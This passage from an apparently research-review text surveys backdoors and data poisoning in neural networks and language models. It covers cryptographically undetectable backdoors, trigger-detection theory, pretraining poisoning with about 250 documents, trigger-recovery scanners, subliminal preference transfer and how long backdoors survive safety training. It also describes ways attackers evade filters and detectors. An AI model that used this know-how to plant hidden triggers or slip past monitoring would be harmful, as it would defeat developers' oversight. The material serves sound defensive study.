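In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes.

Their first backdoor relies on digital signatures. The owner of a private signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature in feasible time. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and the rest as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the model's usual answer.

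An ordinary application practically never contains a valid signature, so the bank's tests won't trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. They assume only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even a bank that had collected many doctored applications couldn't produce a new one.

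This protects the backdoor from someone who can only query the model. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who reads the weights could recognise the signature check itself.

The signature backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network is redundant enough that a small change to any single weight does not affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing it alone, so it makes no adjustments. In theory, a backdoor can therefore be both undetectable to someone who queries the model and immune to ordinary retraining, so there is no trade-off between undetectability and robustness that holds for every attacker and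 defender. In practice, a developer who retrained the model and saw no change would probably become suspicious.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but only in a simple kind of network called a random-feature model. Its answer to an input x is the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

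The computer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights w_i.

The attacker follows this procedure on the client's own data, but draws the random numbers from a source with a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer.

To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to distinguish numbers with this hidden pattern from truly random ones, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Anyone who could solve it efficiently could also use a quantum computer to find unusually short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't do this in feasible time, and they have based new encryption standards on that belief.

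Checking the training data would not reveal this attack because the data is clean. The client could instead supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the company, and require proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works only if the client is buying computing power. A client who relies on the company's expertise doesn't know which training procedure to insist on.

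The backdoor also has weaknesses as an attack. The attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other application. More seriously, Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the secret can efficiently find alterations that work better than the attacker's own, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the idea in working code, but not the reduction on which the proof of hardness depends.

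### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage and that even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly detect. It works in deeper networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole numbers into m and the later layers roughly preserve distances. The attacker tampers only with the first layer's randomness and leaves the training data unchanged.

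Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this one gives the attacker a secret pattern that changes an input a great deal but leaves the model's output almost unchanged. The attacker could use it to make two different things look the same to a system that compares them. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs that the model confuses nearly as badly.

If n numbers are compressed into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million numbers into 400 gives 0.02, and a tester with that advantage does barely better than a coin flip. But Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on small pictures of clothing compressed 784 pixels into 256, which gives 0.57, so the bound guarantees little for that network. They also prove that a fast test can achieve an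 advantage of around √(m/n). This is too large to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense, so "statistically undetectable" is not strictly stronger here than the computational standard.

Experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the secret is very hard to find. In single random layers with 100 inputs, the planted pattern produced an output of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from any of three search algorithms was 0.03. At that planting strength, however, the proof that models with and without the backdoor are statistically close no longer applies. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the models apart, but they haven't proved it.

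### Standard networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) try to bring these guarantees to the networks that developers use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, they edit the weights of trained image classifiers and add random noise to hide the edits. They prove that detecting the backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time.

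But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same noise added, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise leaves the clean model's answers unchanged, so a fair detector shouldn't reject the noisy version. This is reasonable if the question is whether a model is harmful, but a defender who knows that honest suppliers don't add noise could still treat the noise as a warning sign. Eggen and colleagues developed a similar attack that uses directions the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

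The table shows what the attacker controls in each of these results.

| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | The finished model | Answers only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers | Weights and training data |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Weights |
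| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of a finished model | Weights |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | The training algorithm | Weights |

A data poisoner has none of these powers, because someone else runs the training. Only one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's attacks was both persistent and hard to detect, and it also required control of training.

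### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary model f and the source from which inputs come.
2. Chance selects one input from that source as the trigger.
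3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole model and can draw more inputs from the same source. The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence could be impossible. Suppose every model in some family outputs "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger first could choose an f that outputs "yes" only on the trigger and an f* that outputs "yes" only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a model that outputs "no" on the input he was given, so he could not tell f from f*.

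If the trigger is chosen at random after f is fixed, the defender can collect the model's answers to a random sample of inputs, train a new model on them, and compare the two models' answers to the suspicious input. Since f and f* rarely disagree, most samples contain no input on which they differ, so the new model learns to behave like f. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, much as Levine and Feizi do with separate parts of a training set.

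How well this can work depends on the VC dimension of the family of models, which is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. With samples of about 200,000 answers and enough votes, Christiano and colleagues' method wins at least 99.8% of the time. A backdoor that affects more inputs is harder to flag, because it contaminates more of the samples. For large neural networks the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors.

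The general version of this method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn the family of models from examples, an efficient defence exists too.

Defending against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves that deep together receive at most about one input in a million. The trigger for a backdoor that changes very few answers has to be at a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check how many questions the input went through.

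If one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence against backdoors can work for every kind of program. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no one can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker could use it to reverse a program's answer on one input and hide the change so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate any such program, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks either.

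But in this proof the attacker writes both the original program and the backdoored one, and both are scrambled. Ordinary training isn't known to produce programs like these. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose calculations take only a few steps from input to output.

### To install a rule is to learn it

A data poisoner has to teach the model his trigger through examples, so he can't choose a program and obfuscate it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this constraint prevents him from using a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

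A trigger rule V takes an input x and gives 1 if x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. If the rule is "contains this word", the defender can block the word. But if it is "written in this style", the attacker can write a new trigger for each one the defender blocks, so the defender needs to learn the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether a poisoner can install a rule that no efficient defender could learn from labelled examples.

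For this argument, poisoning means that the rule affects training only through the examples' labels. The inputs have to come from the same source as those the backdoor will later operate on. The network's design, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on the rule.

Let S be the labelled examples and Train the training procedure, and let B check whether the finished model's backdoor fires on x. Then

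$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

takes in labelled examples and produces a prediction of V for new inputs. By definition, that is a learning algorithm for V. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V=0]$$

For example, if the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the prediction is wrong 6% of the time. Both kinds of error matter because a model that always fires would have a perfect attack success rate without learning any rule.

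If an attacker can install a rule using 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same source can learn it equally well by running the same training procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient training procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning the rule.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender who sees everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. The obfuscated programs of Christiano and colleagues are no threat here because an attacker limited to labels can't choose the program.

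### Two secret rules and four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with between seven and nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and a triggered model was supposed to reply with a fixed hostile sentence. Both rules had the form

$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ge 512$$

where w is a secret list of 16 weights. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and fires if the remainder after division by 1024 is at least 512.

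For the easy rule, one secret position had a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the backdoor fired whenever the number in that position was 512 or more. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. A smaller version shows why the pattern is hard to see without the weights. With weights 3, 7 and 2, the list 4, 1, 8 gives a weighted sum of 35. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, so the rule fires. Changing the 1 to a 2 gives 42, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the rule doesn't fire.

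The attacker and defender each trained the same base model on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker trained it to produce the hostile sentence, while the defender trained it to detect whether an input was a trigger. The table shows their accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training examples |
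|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Both rules were secret, but only the easy one produced a working backdoor, and the defender learned that rule almost as well as the attacker installed it. The attacker and defender both did worse with fewer triggered examples. On Qwen, the attacker scored 0.58 and the defender 0.57 with 100 examples, compared with 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000.

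With the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. An attacker could therefore often have set off the backdoor with one of his own training examples. In the theorem's terms this is a failure, because the model hasn't learned the rule. But it would be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor only once, much as in targeted poisoning.

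The hard rule also doesn't fully test cryptographic hardness. The underlying problem, Learning With Rounding, is thought to be hard when the lists are much longer. With 16 numbers, gradient-based training fails, but a special-purpose algorithm might recover the weights. Kaneko acknowledges that the experiment tests the learner that attackers actually use. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't install this rule from 10,000 triggered examples, which fits the theorem but would be unsurprising even without the theorem.

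### Where the labelled examples come from

In those tests, Kaneko gave the defender correctly labelled triggers. A second experiment measured how hard the triggers were to find. The backdoor fired only when an input contained all k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded how many each side needed to reduce its error to 5%.

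When the defender had correct labels, the typical numbers that the attacker and defender needed were the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more. Each step is roughly a threefold increase, so the test could miss fairly large differences.

Kaneko then had the defender use Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. The defender ran the model on inputs built from these triggers and labelled each input by whether the hostile sentence appeared. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one more step. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

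An attacker can make a rule harder to recover by making it more complicated, but this requires more poisoned data. The defender also had a considerable advantage because it was searching for inputs that produced a known sentence. A real defender may not know what the backdoor is supposed to do.

In a third experiment, Kaneko adapted three published attacks that are meant to be hard to spot. Their triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. None of the triggers was much harder to learn than to install, though each attack may evade particular detectors. The defender again started with labelled triggers.

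### What the theorem leaves out

Many ordinary backdoors are hard to find simply because the defender has never seen a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random string of 20 lowercase letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, too many to try. The rule "contains this string" is very easy to learn from labelled examples, and the theorem shows that a defender with enough of them can recover it, but not how to get a first example containing the trigger. Searching the weights may work, as it did when Kaneko used one or two strings, but nobody has proved that it always will.

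Kaneko states this assumption explicitly and suggests that examples could come from people who test the model for weaknesses or from investigations after an attack. The theorem is therefore most useful once someone has used the backdoor several times. A defender who wants to approve a model before release may have no triggers. If he can't find any, it may be better to remove the backdoor without identifying it, as the oblivious defences of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do for some kinds of data.

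The argument also assumes that someone can tell when the backdoor fires. This is easy if the backdoor makes the model output a fixed hostile sentence. A defender who knows the sentence hardly needs to learn the rule, because they can run the model on any input and check whether the sentence appears. It is much harder if the backdoor makes a classifier output "airplane" or a coding assistant leave a subtle flaw, because the defender would have to know the right answer first.

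Even a defender who learns the rule can't necessarily produce a trigger, just as anyone with a verification key can recognise a valid digital signature but only the owner of the signing key can make one. Kaneko's theorem is about recognising triggers. According to the paper, finding a single trigger, noticing that a model has a backdoor, and removing the backdoor are separate problems. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that poisoned models are detectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense, where a tester has to distinguish them from clean models without any triggers. But none of the cryptographic results shows that a data poisoner can achieve that kind of undetectability.

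For data poisoning, the theorem's largest gap is its restriction to labels. A real poisoner usually writes or alters the examples and so controls their content too. In a clean-label attack, everything the model learns about the trigger comes from that content. Kaneko excludes training inputs optimised against a secret because they come from a different source than the inputs used to test the backdoor. Such inputs could in principle carry information about the secret that labels can't. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses them to obtain cryptographic hardness, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

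## Does the trade-off hold for large language models?

Lukas and Kerschbaum's trade-off is based mostly on image classifiers, where an attacker who wanted a stronger backdoor had to add more poison, which made the attack easier to detect. Large language models train on far more data, much of it from the public web. If an attacker must control a fixed share of that data, poisoning gets harder as the training set grows. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, they become a smaller share of the data as it grows and are easier to hide.

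### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier researchers who studied poisoning in language model pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination.

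The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack didn't work with 100.

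A constant count means that the poison rate shrinks as the model and its training set grow. If m poisoned documents have an average length of L tokens and the model has P parameters, then

$$\text{poison rate}=\frac{mL}{20P}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training text, the share used in one earlier study, would have to plant about 155,000 such documents.

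"Near-constant" is a fair description, although the researchers tested only three counts of poisoned documents. The minimum needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 and differ between model sizes. But the experiment rules out growth in proportion to the training set, which would have raised the minimum about 22-fold. Image models seemed to behave differently, since Lukas and Kerschbaum needed far more poison on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

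The count probably stays constant partly because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against the attacker's rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, again a harmless behaviour. They tested a harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. In that test, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

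The experiments didn't cover models above 13 billion parameters or more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent acting maliciously only in certain situations. They also didn't show whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. The filter would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Someone reading one flagged document a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all.

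Counting the flags wouldn't reveal an attack either. On clean data the filter would flag about a million documents, and that number would vary by about a thousand in either direction by chance, so an extra 248 flags wouldn't stand out. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 400,000.

But a developer can delete everything the filter flags without knowing which documents are poisoned. This removes 1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents. Since 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' tests, even a filter that caught 60% of the poison would have stopped the 250-document attack. An attacker who expected the 99% filter would have to plant about 25,000 documents for 250 to get through.

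This reasoning assumes that the filter catches the same share of poison when an attacker is trying to evade it. Random gibberish is probably easy to filter, but other kinds of poison may not be. The deleted 1% may also contain many unusual but genuine documents, and losing them would hurt performance on rare data, as tolerating poison also does.

The guarantee for spectral signatures helps little when so small a share of the data is poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, it applies only if the poisoned and clean averages are about 1,550 standard deviations apart.

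### Harm to ordinary performance does fade

A developer who can't find the poisoned documents might hope to notice that they have made the model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this kind of harm depends on the poison rate. They trained language models on partly corrupted text, at higher poison rates than most backdoor studies use, and compared each with a matching clean model. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

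$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poison rate. The exponent a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

A simple argument predicts that a is 2. Training on clean data ends at a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 when the loss changes smoothly with the poison rate, so a different exponent needs another explanation.

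They attribute this to clean examples that are rare but very informative. In their solvable model, a form of linear regression, each example carries information about only one of the model's weights. The examples vary enormously in size, and the probability that a clean one is larger than t is t^{−q}. The learner limits the influence of large examples by clipping them at τ. Lowering τ reduces the poison's influence but also discards useful information from the rare examples.

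When the number of examples per weight stays fixed as the poison rate falls, the harm is

$$\Delta\approx K\tau^{-q}+C'\varepsilon\tau^2$$

The first term is the information lost to clipping. The second comes from the few weights that receive a poisoned example. Each of these weights can be badly wrong because it has too little clean data to outweigh the poison. The best choice of τ balances the two terms and gives harm proportional to ε^{q/(q+2)}.

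When every weight has abundant data, each receives some poison, but clean examples dilute it. The harm is then proportional to

$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2$$

and the best τ gives ε^{2−2/q}. For q = 2, the exponents have these consequences:

| Setting | Exponent | Harm when the poison rate falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of examples per weight | 1/2 | Falls 10-fold |
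| Abundant data for every weight | 1 | Falls 100-fold |
| Smooth loss, no rare informative examples | 2 | Falls 10,000-fold |

The theory, like Lu and colleagues' poison-rate threshold, concerns harm on ordinary inputs rather than whether a trigger works, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. If m of N training documents are poisoned, the poison rate is m/N, and for any positive exponent the harm shrinks as N grows and m stays fixed. An attacker would therefore need more documents to do the same general damage to a larger model. But a fixed set of documents might still plant a working backdoor at every model size, while becoming harder to detect in tests of overall quality as models grow.

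The link from the regression model to real language models depends on assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues have not established. They also warn that the pattern may not hold at arbitrarily small poison rates, and the rates in Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests were very small.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Adding clean data doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' largest model reacted to the trigger about as strongly as their smallest, despite a much lower poison rate. A detector that examines the trained model looks for this reaction, so a lower poison rate doesn't necessarily help the attacker evade it. Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector, for instance, still identified poisoned CLIP models reliably.

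A language model has too many possible triggers to test one by one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples from its training data. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and they found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

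Their scanner prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 outputs, and extracts the strings that recur. It then tests whether any of these strings affects the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

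The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made models repeat a fixed hostile sentence, which is unpleasant but harmless. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code, which is harmful. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass that test about 5% of the time. Scanning a large public library of models would require a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

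These results support the view that strong poisons are easier to detect, since the scanner relies on the model having learned the poison thoroughly. But Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning on conversations, and the same formatting might not draw out poison hidden in ordinary web pages. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

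It also depends on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that defenders with realistic access can recover triggers, but leaves open whether they can do so when a few tokens can't describe the trigger.

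A defender can also search for the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it started from and measures how strongly the changes in early layers act on each token. Khilar does the same for several clean fine-tuned models to see which changes are normal. In the main test, the triggers made two small models agree with a user's wrong answers on a synthetic task. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in this test, the most suspicious token was part of the real trigger.

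An attacker who knew the test could evade it by penalising the suspicious changes during training. The test then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. But this attacker controls the training, which a data poisoner doesn't. Khilar reads the main result as support for Kaneko's argument that a defender can recover what a model can learn from poisoned data.

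Finding a trigger doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the test had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that switch language after a known trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response.

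Many of these experiments use harmless behaviours for ethical reasons. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that harmful triggers can make a model behave worse even when the trigger is absent. Such side effects could help a defender, so a detector's results on harmless backdoors may not carry over to harmful ones.

### Poison in examples that look ordinary

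A filter can also fail because no single document looks wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a "teacher" model that preferred cats wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists sometimes picked up the preference, although the lists never mentioned cats.

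The effect was fragile in Nief and colleagues' tests on openly available models. It appeared only when they used LoRA, a common way to save computing power by training a small add-on to the model's weights. It was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each conversation. One student's rate of naming the wolf as its favourite animal rose from 9% to 50% when the training and test instructions matched, but only to 13% when the researchers removed the instructions from the test.

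In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) obtained a more robust effect from ordinary questions and short answers. The poison made models favor a chosen person, country or religion, even when the teacher and student models came from different companies. The researchers tested these preferences, which are not dangerous actions, as a stand-in for models that secretly serve someone's interests.

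The filters that the researchers reported on in detail caught no more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate. One of these filters was a language model that was given the poisoning method and the target. Rewriting every answer with another model worked better. The table shows how often two models named the target as their favourite, compared with a control in which the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

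| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, rewritten | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Rewriting weakened the attack in seven of the eight cases, sometimes by more than half, though it rarely came close to eliminating it. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points could be chance.

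Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed, but these datasets were a poor test of them. Almost every example was poisoned, so there was no small group for either method to separate from the rest.

This kind of poison doesn't follow the constant-count rule. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Clean answers to everyday questions probably shift the model back towards its normal preferences, whereas clean documents rarely contain anything about a secret trigger. An attacker who wants to spread a preference through ordinary-looking examples would therefore need more of them as the training set grew.

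The preference was also easier to find in the finished model than in the data. Asking poisoned models directly about their favourite things raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Draganov and colleagues then used a half-poisoned training set to make the preference depend on a trigger. Direct questions were much less effective on these models, and the poison still survived the informed filter and rewriting.

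### Surviving later training

Language models usually go through several more training stages after pretraining, and each could weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the English-to-German backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

Other evidence suggests that backdoors can last. Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which gibberish backdoors survived the training that makes a model follow instructions and match people's preferences. Those models had at most seven billion parameters, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, which is far more than 250 documents.

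Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied the hostile-sentence and insecure-code backdoors that the Microsoft team later used to test its scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these backdoors survived three kinds of safety training. One kind, training the model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. Larger models in the 2024 study were more likely to keep their backdoors, but the researchers had not planted the backdoors during pretraining.

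*From Poisoned to Aware* also concludes that existing safety training largely fails against backdoors, because developers don't know the triggers. It proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which developers could then use to repair it.

The scanner found most backdoors of a type known to resist safety training, which fits Lukas and Kerschbaum's claim that persistent backdoors are detectable. But Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether their own models' backdoors would survive such training, or whether the scanner still works after the kind of training that made backdoors harder to detect. Researchers also still lack a measurement of how many poisoned pretraining documents a backdoor needs to survive all the later stages of training. If that number is much higher than 250, or grows with the amount of later training, lasting pretraining poison is harder to hide than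 the pretraining results suggest.
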